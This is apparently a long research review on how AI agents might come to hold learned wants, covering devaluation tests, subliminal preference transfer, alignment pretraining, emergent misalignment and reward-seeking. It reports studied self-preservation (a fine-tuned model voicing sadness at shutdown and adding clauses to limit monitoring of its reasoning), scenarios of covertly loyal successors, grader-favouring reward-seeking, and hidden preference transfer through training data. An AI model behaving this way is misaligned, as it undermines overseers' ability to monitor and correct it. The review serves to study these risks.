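In a full devaluation test, nobody would have asked the agent to earn money, and it would have other work to do. Suppose an agent's job is to sort a company's archive. It can also do small chores that pay credits, and credits buy a search tool that speeds up the sorting. After the agent has used the tool for a while, the shop that sells such tools closes for good, and the agent discovers this when it next tries to buy something. The chores still pay. The researchers count how many it does, and they sometimes remove the usual chore to see whether it looks for another way to earn. The three explanations predict different behaviour:

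| Situation | Final want for money | Instrumental want | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits buy a useful tool | Earns more than the tool costs | Earns enough for the tool | Earns only what the archive job requires |
| Credits buy nothing | Keeps earning, even if the archive suffers | Stops on learning that the shop has closed | Stops on learning that the shop has closed |
| The job is over, but credits buy things again | Keeps earning | Earns if credits serve some other goal it has | Stops |

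The last situation matters because an obedient agent may want credits in order to finish its job, so researchers can't tell whether it has a further goal of its own until the job is over.

Researchers should also vary what they call the currency. If an agent absorbed its want from people, it should care more about dollars than about points with an invented name. An agent that collects anything with a counter may just be treating the task as a game. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models about two currencies of equal value, one of which people tended to prefer. Once neither currency bought anything, an agent that only used money to buy things would have no reason to earn either, but one that had adopted people's preference might keep earning the popular one.

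To test for a desire for status, the researchers could replace the credits with a public list of the best archivists. At first, a high place on the list would bring help from other agents. Once the agent learned that nobody read the list any more, the researchers would see whether it still tried to climb. None of the experiments described here combines a useless reward, an unrelated job and the freedom to ignore the reward, though someone may have run such a test elsewhere.

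## Can a model pick up a new want from examples or from company?

Most of the tests on money and status used finished models, so nobody could be sure where a model's preferences came from. Researchers can learn more by training a preference into a model and comparing that model with a similar one that did not get the same examples. They have done this with preferences ranging from a liking for cats to a wish not to be shut down.

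A trained preference may not be a want. A model that answers "cats" when someone asks for its favourite animal has only stated an opinion. If it also becomes gushing and playful, it may have adopted a persona that happens to be fond of cats. It has a want only if it steers towards some outcome involving cats, and a preference that vanished as soon as developers trained the model on something else would hardly count as a want.

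### Text about how AIs behave

If a model draws on stories about AI when it presents itself as an assistant, changing those stories should change how it behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model received ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI, which made up about 9 per cent of the main collection. The other two received the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. These documents described AIs that faced important decisions and behaved either well or badly, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

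The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Tice and colleagues call the second choice misaligned.

In the scenarios that the synthetic documents covered, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. The rate was 31 per cent for the model trained on little text about AI, 51 per cent for the one given extra stories of bad behaviour, and 9 per cent for the one given extra stories of good behaviour. In another 1,503 scenarios that the documents did not cover, the stories of good behaviour cut the rate from 40 per cent to 6, while the stories of bad behaviour made no difference. Adding good examples worked better than limiting text about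 AI, perhaps because a model trained without examples of an AI resisting temptation has none to imitate when a scenario presents a temptation.

All four models then received the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model given ordinary text now chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the one given stories of good behaviour did so 9 per cent of the time. The model that had read bad examples throughout pretraining also ended up less misaligned than the one given ordinary text, possibly because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly. But when the researchers added bad examples only late in training, some of the harm lasted.

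The good examples had an effect that survived further training, which most experiments of this kind can't show. But the experiment tested only single choices between two written options. The models never had to build a successor or deal with an engineer who interfered, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured propensities, not the ability to act on them. They also trained each version only once, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that large developers now use. The results are better evidence of how the models expect an AI assistant to behave than of any goal the models would pursue.

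### A liking for owls in a list of numbers

The synthetic documents described the behaviour they were meant to encourage, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can take on a preference from data that never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers take two copies of a language model, a teacher and a student. They give the teacher a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) that says it loves owls. They then ask it to continue lists of numbers, and throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers.

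Next they fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. The student never receives the sentence about owls, but when asked afterwards for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

The effect is stronger when the student has less freedom to change. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats. The student named the cat 3 per cent of the time when they adjusted all its parameters, but 87 per cent of the time when they froze those parameters and trained only a very small add-on, called a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Giving the student more lists also strengthened the liking, as did penalising large changes to it. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting changes favours simple solutions. If a student can change in only a few ways, becoming a little more like a cat-lover may be easier than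 learning thousands of separate habits with numbers.

Other researchers had concluded that the effect depends on adapters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that adjusting all the parameters failed to pass on a liking in three models of seven or eight billion parameters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) took a similar view, partly because the effect seemed to fade when the adapter was very small or very large. But when Feng and colleagues chose a suitable learning rate for each adapter size, the smallest adapters worked best. They also found that a student can acquire the liking without an adapter, but needs far more data.

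Even data about what people like can carry a hidden preference. Feng and colleagues also tested logit-linear selection, which starts with an existing collection of paired replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. Suppose the teacher model normally assigns the better reply twice the probability of the worse one, but four times the probability when its system prompt mentions owls. The pair's score is log 4 − log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores and train a student model to favour the better replies. This selection can still give the student the teacher's liking for owls, even though the replies and ratings are unchanged. A developer who lets one model choose which rated pairs to train another on could pass on a preference by accident.

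### Why the starting point matters

A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how a liking can pass from one model to another through numbers. Its liking for cats is a, and its habits with numbers depend on a + b. The teacher and the student both start with a = 0 and b = 0. Training the teacher to like cats raises its a to 1, which also raises a + b to 1 and so changes its habits with numbers.

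The student now learns to match those habits. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. Here a and b have equal effects, so both rise to 0.5. The student's habits with numbers then match the teacher's, and its liking for cats has risen from 0 to 0.5, although none of the examples were about cats.

If the student had started with a = 0 and b = 2, its habits with numbers would have been at 2. Training on the same lists of numbers would have brought them down to 1 by lowering both parameters by 0.5. The student's liking for cats would then have been −0.5, a slight dislike.

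Cloud and colleagues proved a general theorem about students that share a starting point with their teacher. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains the geometry. Let θ₀ stand for all the parameters of the original model. The teacher's parameters are θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ (delta) is the direction in which its new preference moved it and ε (epsilon) is how far it moved. The student makes a small change δ. Its squared distance from the teacher then changes by

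‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ·Δ)

The first term is the squared length of the student's step. The product δ·Δ measures how far the step goes in the teacher's direction. If the product is positive and the step is small enough, the expression is negative, so the student has moved closer to the teacher. In the example above, the step is (0.5, 0.5), the direction is (1, 0) and ε is 1. The expression is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the squared distance falls from 1 to 0.5.

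The product will usually be positive because the teacher's outputs differ from the student's only as a result of the teacher's move. When the student corrects the difference, it tends to move in the same direction. At worst, the outputs contain no information about the teacher's move, and the student doesn't move in that direction at all.

The theorem covers one small training step from the shared starting point, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whole training runs with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, starting from the same random parameters, learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images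 of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student then recognised an average of 55 per cent of real digits, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the change that would help the student match the meaningless outputs with the one that would help it recognise digits. The two changes pointed slightly the same way on 78 per cent of steps, but on average they were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). When they removed the shared part from each step, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, though it matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. A student can therefore learn a great deal from a tiny overlap that continues throughout training.

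A student that shares its teacher's starting point does not always pick up the teacher's traits. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained teachers to recognise digits and clothes, then taught them to confuse trousers with sandals. Students with the same starting parameters were trained only to match the teachers' outputs on digits. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. In a simpler, narrow network the student made the error about 41 per cent as often as its teacher, and in a quantum neural network about 95 per cent as often. Zhang and Chen attribute the difference to how much of the teacher's change is visible in the outputs that the student copies. In experiments with random noise as input, they also found that transfer weakens if the teacher moves too far from the shared starting point.

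A shared start isn't strictly necessary either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer, though much weaker, between models with different starting parameters, different training text and even different designs. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues instead that a shared start is necessary, because the student needs the same internal connections between likings and number patterns as the teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo compared students of a teacher that liked a particular animal with students trained on numbers from a model without that liking. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97 per cent of students became more likely to name the animal than any comparison student did, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the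 training text differed, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points.

A teacher model may pass on some of its liking in a form that different models can share. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping each number's frequency the same. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer between copies of the same model in the Pythia family, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo family. The order of the numbers, or how they related to the prompt, must therefore have mattered more in OLMo.

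A model's own answers also don't reliably predict what it will pass on. For some experiments, Tang and colleagues trained the teacher on synthetic documents that presented the bear as the animal people love most, a method that *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) also uses. First-person documents gave the teacher a stronger preference for bears than third-person documents did, but students of the teacher trained on first-person documents acquired less of that preference.

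### Does the student want cats?

Nief and colleagues' best evidence that the liking is fragile comes from changing the system prompt. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a student model, Qwen, on numbers from a teacher model that loved wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers about its favourite animal. It did so in 13 per cent of answers without a system prompt, and in only 1 per cent with a prompt that identified it as Qwen. Before the fine-tuning, the figure was about 9 per cent.

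In students fine-tuned with the usual Qwen prompt, they also traced much of the effect to the model's processing of the word "Qwen". When they switched the adapter on only for that word, most of the liking for the teacher's animal appeared, but very little did when they switched it on everywhere else. This looks less like a want than a habit triggered by a familiar cue, since a person who wanted to see wolves would still want to if someone called them by another name.

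Other results suggest that students pick up something broader than a trained answer. Feng and colleagues also gave students everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story, and counted how often the teacher's animal appeared. Some students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal still put the teacher's animal into their stories. If a student adds cats to a story that nobody asked to be about cats, its liking for them has begun to influence its behaviour. But a student can mention cats without pursuing them. A better test would give the student a budget for a village fair and see whether it paid for a cat show, and whether it looked for another hall after the first one refused animals.

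Feng and colleagues measured the liking at the end of fine-tuning, so their results don't show how long it would last if developers then trained the student for a different job.

### Preferences that nobody taught

Fine-tuning a model to make one claim about itself can change its answers on many other topics. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, normally denies being conscious. *Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short questions and answers in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. The study then tested it on 20 preferences that the examples had not mentioned.

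The model now said it wanted lasting memory and more independence, and that it deserved moral consideration. It sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. The researchers saw no clear change in whether it wanted a body or minded testers attacking it to find its weaknesses. Their comparisons included models trained to claim that they were not conscious or that they were toasters. Two models with publicly available parameters, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions as GPT-4.1 but less strongly.

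The change also affected some of the model's actions. When asked to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of language models, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. But it acted on its preferences only when the researchers invited it to, whereas a person who wanted privacy would probably defend it without being invited to. The model continued to help with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers did not see it sabotage any.

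GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning shifted even further when its prompt told it to act as though it were conscious. This suggests that the 600 examples mostly taught the model which character to present, and that it could already produce that character's opinions. A commenter on the researchers' post similarly suggested that because people often connect consciousness with moral standing, a model that takes itself to be conscious will conclude that it deserves privacy and a right to exist. If so, fine-tuning gave the model something like a new belief about itself, which led to the preferences. Imitating people does not fully explain them, since a version trained to claim that it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently.

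Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the models after their ordinary post-training and then tested them, so it is unclear whether the new preferences would survive more training. They also warn that a model's stated preferences do not always predict its behavior. They note that Anthropic has reported expressions of sadness about conversations ending from Claude Opus 4.6, which was trained on text that allows that it may have something like emotions. This hints that similar preferences can appear in a model trained by other methods.

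In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) directly trained five small models to make such statements. They asked the models questions such as "Do you want to continue existing?" Each model's original version scored the answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that expressed feelings and intentions most strongly. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same models with the rewards reversed. The expressive versions were less prone to flattery on questions designed to draw it, but did worse on a test of truthfulness.

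Training a model to talk about its own feelings thus affected how it handled questions about other things. But the reward depended only on what the model said. A model could have earned the highest score by saying it feared shutdown, and nothing in the training would have encouraged it to avoid being shut down.

### From insecure code to a bad character

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. Feng and colleagues describe earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code (code that attackers can exploit) became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

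On the persona view, the examples make the model more likely to present a bad character in general, because a character who quietly hands people unsafe programs is probably not very trustworthy in other ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report two findings that fit this explanation. A model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterward. The fine-tuning also shifted activations in partly the same directions for the training examples and for the unrelated test questions. Both findings suggest that the fine-tuning drew on something already in the model.

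Zhang and colleagues also describe the misalignment as uneven across questions, which makes it difficult to attribute to a single new aim. A model might give a cruel answer to one question and a dishonest answer to another without trying to bring anything about. To show that it had acquired a want, researchers would have to find an outcome that its various misdeeds served, then see whether it changed its methods when they stopped working. If insecure code helped it get access to other people's computers, for example, it should start writing secure code once that worked better.

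Developers can prevent at least some of the spread. Feng and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning for departing from the original model's behaviour, and the model then learned the narrow bad behaviour without the broad one. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs did not give similar protection. Tice and colleagues found that their models' good conduct survived ordinary post-training, but the models were still vulnerable to emergent misalignment. A disposition may survive one kind of further training and not another, so a single test of whether it lasts is not enough.

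### Agents that agree on a letter

A model's parameters usually stay fixed once people start using it, but other agents can still influence it through the text it receives. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with groups of 24 agents that all ran on the same model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's prompt described its last five rounds but did not mention that it belonged to a group.

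All four models the researchers tested eventually produced groups in which everyone picked the same letter. Three did so by about the fifteenth round, counted across the population. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. In a version with two letters, agents nearly always kept their letter if it matched in their first round and switched if it didn't. Since a popular letter is more likely to match, a small early lead tended to grow until everyone used that letter.

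Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when agents with no memory of earlier rounds had shown no preference between them. In the two-letter version, the researchers traced this to how agents responded to earlier rounds. After one pattern of two rounds, agents chose M 85 per cent of the time. After the same pattern with the letters swapped, they chose Q 45 per cent of the time. The group therefore developed a preference that its members had not shown at the start.

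The agents' instructions awarded points for matching, which is enough to explain why they picked the common letter, so their choice doesn't show that they acquired a want from company. The prompt also asked each agent to predict a player's next move, and a good forecaster would have produced the same convention. In human mimetic desire, by contrast, seeing someone reach for an object makes the object itself more attractive.

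The researchers also ran something close to a devaluation test. After a group had settled on one letter, they added agents that always picked the other. When they added enough of these agents, the rest of the group switched, though it took more to displace a letter that the model's agents tended to favour. An agent that wanted the original letter for its own sake would have kept choosing it and accepted the losses.

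Conformity can also show up in a conversation with one person. In a test that Ishikawa and colleagues used, a model answers a factual question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers count how often the model changes its answer. A change from wrong to right may mean that the model has reconsidered, but if it gives up a right answer, it may be yielding to pressure. Asking the same question in a new conversation could show whether the pressure had any lasting effect. A model with fixed parameters and no stored memory would have no trace of the first user's doubts.

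### Posts without much influence

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a less controlled setting than a game with letters. Agents there post and reply to one another, often about government, religion and their own identity. If company alone could give them new preferences, their posts should change as they interact.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found little sign of this. The network's average content soon stabilized, while individual agents kept posting about different things. They largely ignored the community's feedback and did not adapt to the agents they talked to. Their writing seemed to depend on their underlying model or their first instructions. No agent kept a leading position for long, and the agents had no shared memory of who had been influential.

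*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises several other studies with similar findings. Active agents became connected to almost all the others within a day, but they answered one another much less than people do on Reddit or Bluesky. Coordinated activity came in short bursts. An agent on Moltbook could therefore announce a new religion and get replies without anyone coming to care about it.

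These studies examined posts, so they could have missed changes in what agents did elsewhere. Still, it makes sense that the results differ from those of the letter game, where each agent gained by matching its partner and had a record of recent successes in its prompt. If an agent on Moltbook neither gains from agreement nor remembers who agreed with it, other agents' posts would have little influence on it.

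### What would make the influence last?

The agents in the letter game had a record of only five rounds, so after five rounds with a new letter, nothing in an agent's prompt would show that the old one had been popular. A longer record would make the convention harder to displace, especially if the agent could choose what to keep.

Many agents can write notes and read them later. Suppose an agent that sorts a company's archive notices that the other archivists send it help whenever it tops the list of best archivists. It writes, "Stay at the top of the list." The next morning it remembers nothing of the previous day except this note, and it tries to stay at the top. Because the note leaves out the reason, the agent may keep trying after the help has stopped. It would then treat staying at the top as an end rather than a means, and this disposition would last as long as the note did.

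Notes can also pass from one agent to another. A note will spread if each copy leads other agents to write more than one new copy before someone deletes it, and will die out if it leads to fewer. A note that tells agents to recommend it to others would therefore have an advantage over a more useful note without that instruction. Deleting the files should still remove the disposition, unless someone has trained a model on what the agents did in the meantime.

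There would be no such easy remedy under continual learning, in which a system's parameters keep changing while people use it, because approval from other agents could gradually alter the model itself. Even that would not guarantee a lasting want. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, a learner kept pursuing the green square after its caregiver left because a separate network continued to supply the reward. An agent that kept learning without a similar source of reward might lose its preference for the top of the list once the help stopped.

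Developers can produce a slower version of the same process by training each new model on what earlier ones wrote. Subliminal learning suggests how this could make a temporary influence last. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with numbers, the teacher loved cats only because of its prompt, and its parameters never changed. The student trained on its output had the preference in its own parameters and needed no such prompt. If agents picked up a preference from one another's messages, a successor trained on their work might acquire it in the same way, even if developers had first removed every sentence that mentioned it.

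Transfer would be strongest if the successor were built from the same original model. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that the preference might then appear only under familiar instructions, but a new archivist may well receive the old one's system prompt. Researchers could test for a lasting effect by training a successor on the agents' ordinary work, giving it no notes, and putting it among colleagues who ignore the list. They could then change its system prompt and see whether it still tried to reach the top.

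## How do learned wants differ from hard-wired objectives?

An archivist agent that learns from its colleagues to want a higher place on a list has a want that nobody wrote down. When a designer gives a robot a point for every unit of charge, the rule for earning points is explicit. That rule doesn't settle what the robot will come to want, though it may make the robot look more predictable than the archivist. Among the things people call hard-wired objectives, reward signals in brains and in code are the most useful to compare with learned wants, because learned wants usually grow out of them.

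| Point of comparison | Hard-wired objective | Learned want |
|---|---|---|
| What fixes its content | Genes or a designer | Experience, starting from whatever the learner already has |
| New situations | The same input sets it off everywhere | Depends on what the learner took the goal to be |
| Change with experience | None, though its urgency may vary | Can grow, fade or give way to another |
| Inspection and editing | Easy in code, hard in a brain | Hard in a neural network; people can report and argue about theirs |
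| Conflicts | Built-in strengths or rankings | Learned strengths and, in people, often others' approval |

A newborn finds milk rewarding because of its genes. A woman might want to win her town's baking prize because the town has one, and perhaps because her aunt once won it. The robots that Baldassarre and colleagues imagine have both kinds of want. Their designer hard-wires a need for charge. When a robot touches a charger, it gets a utility (a number for how desirable its situation is) of 1 minus its battery level, so a robot with 30 per cent charge gets 0.7. The robot also learns missions from its user. She might say "Robot: well done!" when it does what she wanted, and leave it to work out what those occasions have in common.

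Hard-wired objectives carry over to new situations more simply than learned wants do. Sugar tastes sweet in any country, and so does a sweetener with no calories. A charger in a new building gives the robot the same utility as the old one did. A learned want can carry over in more than one way. If the baker moves to a town without a baking prize, she may enter the flower show, or she may just bake for her neighbours. If the user has praised the robot only for putting pears in a blue box, it may want pears in boxes or it may want things in blue containers. The user will find out which it wants when she gives it a red box.

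Learned wants can fade or change in ways that hard-wired objectives don't. People keep getting hungry however often they eat, but a baker who becomes depressed may stop enjoying baking and then stop wanting to bake. Similarly, the robot's need for charge always follows the same formula, even though a full battery makes it less urgent. Its mission, however, can change when the user starts praising something else.

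A programmer can read and delete the line of code that rewards battery charge, but nobody can read a person's hunger that way. Learned wants in a neural network are spread over many parameters, and researchers have so far found patterns for traits such as flattery more easily than for particular goals. People can say what they want, though they may be mistaken, and others can try to change their minds. In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less, even though she has tasted nothing new and is presumably as hungry as before.

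Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that a designer could rank a robot's conflicting desires, so that it cleans a house only if it can do so without hurting anyone. They also suggest that the robot could choose among its desires at random, with better odds for those that currently have higher priority. Nobody sets such priorities for a dieter, whose decision to eat a doughnut may depend on when she last ate and, if Byrnes is right about approval, on whose opinion she has in mind.

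### Two designs that contain both

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a machine that would have a fixed objective but learn nearly everything else. As Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes it, one part of the machine proposes a series of actions, and a learned model of the world predicts their results. A cost module scores those results with a single number that represents the machine's "discomfort". The machine picks the series with the lowest predicted discomfort, takes the first action, and repeats the process.

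The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage, and learning can't change it. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost. Suppose a robot with little charge left can keep vacuuming or leave for its dock. Over the next minute, vacuuming has an intrinsic cost of 1 and leaving has a cost of 2. But the critic has learned that robots that keep vacuuming tend to run out of charge, so it predicts a later cost of 20 for vacuuming and 3 for leaving. The totals are 21 for vacuuming and 5 for leaving, so the robot leaves.

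LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to stay fixed so that the machine could not drift into bad behaviour. The cost is not completely fixed, however, because another module could adjust it to suit the task.

*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) treats changes in the critic as a model of the influence of culture, norms and other people. But the critic is meant to forecast intrinsic cost. If people taught the robot to value medals, the critic should rate medals highly only as long as it expected them to reduce discomfort, perhaps because they brought praise and the designer had made praise rewarding. The robot's want for medals would then be instrumental. It could want them for their own sake only if the critic kept a mistaken forecast, or if someone gave the critic another purpose. LeCun's slides leave some room for this, and LeCun (2022) also uses the trainable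 part to implement subgoals and describes it as configurable. Meta AI acknowledged that LeCun had yet to define how to train the critic, so the proposal doesn't explain how the robot would acquire a culture's wants.

Baldassarre and colleagues' Purpose Framework gives learned wants more independence. A mission doesn't have to serve the robot's needs, because it takes its utility from the user's purpose. By definition, if three apples in a basket are worth 0.8 to the user, they are worth 0.8 to the robot. This assumes that the robot has understood her purpose. A real robot would have to infer it from examples or rely on her description, which it might interpret differently than she does.

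Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imagined robot that needs charge and smiling company and, at first, has no mission. It gets a utility of 1 when it visits people during the day, because they smile, and nothing at night, because they are asleep. Its user then gives it the mission of visiting people during the day, which adds another 1 for each daytime visit. The robot still visits people at night, because the mission doesn't penalize night visits. So the user adds a reward of 1 for recharging at night and a penalty of 10 for visiting people then. A robot that recharges and visits people in the same night now scores 1 − 10 = −9 on its missions.

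The robot understood its first mission, but the user had left out something she cared about and noticed only when she saw what the robot did at night. A designer who hard-wires a need can make the same mistake, but a user can correct a mission without rewriting the robot's code.

### Updating too much and too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two opposite ways learned wants can go wrong. He imagines a future AI that learns throughout its life, as people do. One algorithm teaches it facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. Another changes its desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it, and wants to do it again. The more this second kind of learning continues, the more closely the AI's desires match its reward function. Byrnes calls it over-sculpting when the desires come to match the function's mistakes too. For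 example, if people's ratings are part of the reward, the AI may come to favour forcing people to rate it highly.

LeCun's list of possible intrinsic costs includes social ones, such as finding people's praise and joy rewarding. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines how engineers might build them. Workers score video frames from 1 to 10 on things such as how happy the people nearby seem and whether anyone is praising the robot. A network learns to predict the scores, and the engineers freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. The robot then finds that films of happy people score well, starts editing them, and discovers that a strange texture scores higher than any real person's happiness. The hard-wired objective in this example is itself a learned network, and because it is frozen, further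 learning doesn't correct its mistakes.

Stopping updates to an AI's desires to keep them good may lock in a wrong desire it has already learned. Trainers once rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite this as a case of the right output for the wrong reason. If the trainers had moved the coin during training, further rewards could have corrected the agent, but once they switched learning off, it would keep running right wherever the coin was.

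Byrnes calls updating too little "under-sculpting", and he worries most about how vague concepts will apply in unfamiliar cases. Suppose engineers make an AI want to be "corrigible", meaning open to people's guidance and correction, and then freeze that desire. The AI later has to decide whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. What we associate with corrigibility gives it reasons both for and against doing so. A person would keep thinking about the case and notice how each possibility felt. An AI without human social instincts would have no such feelings and might form a preference almost at random.

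There may also be no good moment to stop. Byrnes doubts that "don't mislead people" is a simpler lesson than "don't get caught misleading people". He thinks an AI would probably learn the second, bad lesson first, because people's annoyance follows directly from catching the AI.

People's compassion may depend on a more selective pause in learning. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to recognise another person's suffering while people are physically present, and largely stops revising what it has learned when they are not. Otherwise, someone who took advantage of an absent friend without anything bad happening would learn to care a little less about absent friends each time. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner kept its caregiver's values in a similar way, because its internal model learned only while she was there. Such a pause can also preserve mistakes. Someone whose fear of spiders is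 set off by the mere thought of one may stay afraid even after meeting thousands of harmless spiders.

One reader objected that people lived beside slaves for centuries and could see their suffering every day, yet mostly felt no compassion for them. He thinks people learn much of their morality from culture and by reasoning about what they already feel. Someone who hears the argument for caring equally about everyone may at first only understand it, then come to feel it years later. If he is right, a want can come from an idea as well as from a reward, which would make it harder to tell when an AI's desires had stopped changing.

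### Does a trained system want its reward?

Over-sculpting is a danger only if training makes a system's desires follow its reward closely. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that we shouldn't expect trained systems to care mainly about reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to put the rubbish there, such as recognising it and reaching for it. Later, the robot works out what the button does. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made it want to do that. If it wants the rubbish put away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot devoted to pressing the button would stop tidying.

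Turner argues that although training favours whichever systems get the most reward, it equally favours anything that always accompanies reward in training, as tokens did for the robot that was rewarded for charge. Mathematical proofs show that some learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but only under unrealistic conditions. Under those conditions, a learner would eventually travel across the world to take cocaine if cocaine was rewarding enough. People can avoid trying cocaine and keep wanting other things.

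Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that a robot that hit the button by accident early in training might learn to seek it. He also limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning ahead, and says he has not analysed systems that start from a pretrained language model.

Critics replied that other systems do plan for reward. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, searches for the moves most likely to win, and LeCun's machine would search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Critics also argued that even a simple training method could produce a system that contains a reward-seeking planner, much as evolution, which does not plan, produced people who do. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis about trained models because wanting reward is a simple goal that requires no reasoning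 about why reward would be useful.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, looked for reward-seeking in a language model. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader (the process that scores answers in training) rewards one style of Python code, while the developer's leadership prefers another. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote programs. If the first copy used the first style in 70 per cent of its programs and the second copy used it in 30 per cent, the "grader gap" would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Because the grader and the leadership preferred different styles, a model that only wanted to please everyone would have no reason to choose the grader's.

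Researchers tested several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow from early to late stages, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In a test where a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise, the late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. As a check, they also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

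This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model act on its beliefs about reward. It limits how far Turner's argument applies to current systems, but doesn't refute it, because he had set pretrained models aside. It also doesn't show that a model wants reward for its own sake. A model might side with the grader to avoid being modified, and Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both cases. They could distinguish the two by convincing a model that its scores would no longer affect anything and seeing whether it still tried to earn high ones.

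### Why would anyone agree to want something else?

A planner has a reason to protect its goals. Byrnes imagines a man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament. Someone offers him a drug that would make him perfectly content with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed, and it would probably fail if he stopped caring. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that depends on future effort. Yet people often welcome changes in what they want, and look back on them as growing wiser.

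In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes traces the difference to Approval Reward. Wanting something mainly makes one more likely to get it, so a planner that values a cure for cancer will also value its own desire to find one. People can also judge a desire by how it would look to those they admire. If a woman's friends respect people who change their minds, she can take pride in changing hers, because this process doesn't favour the desires she already has.

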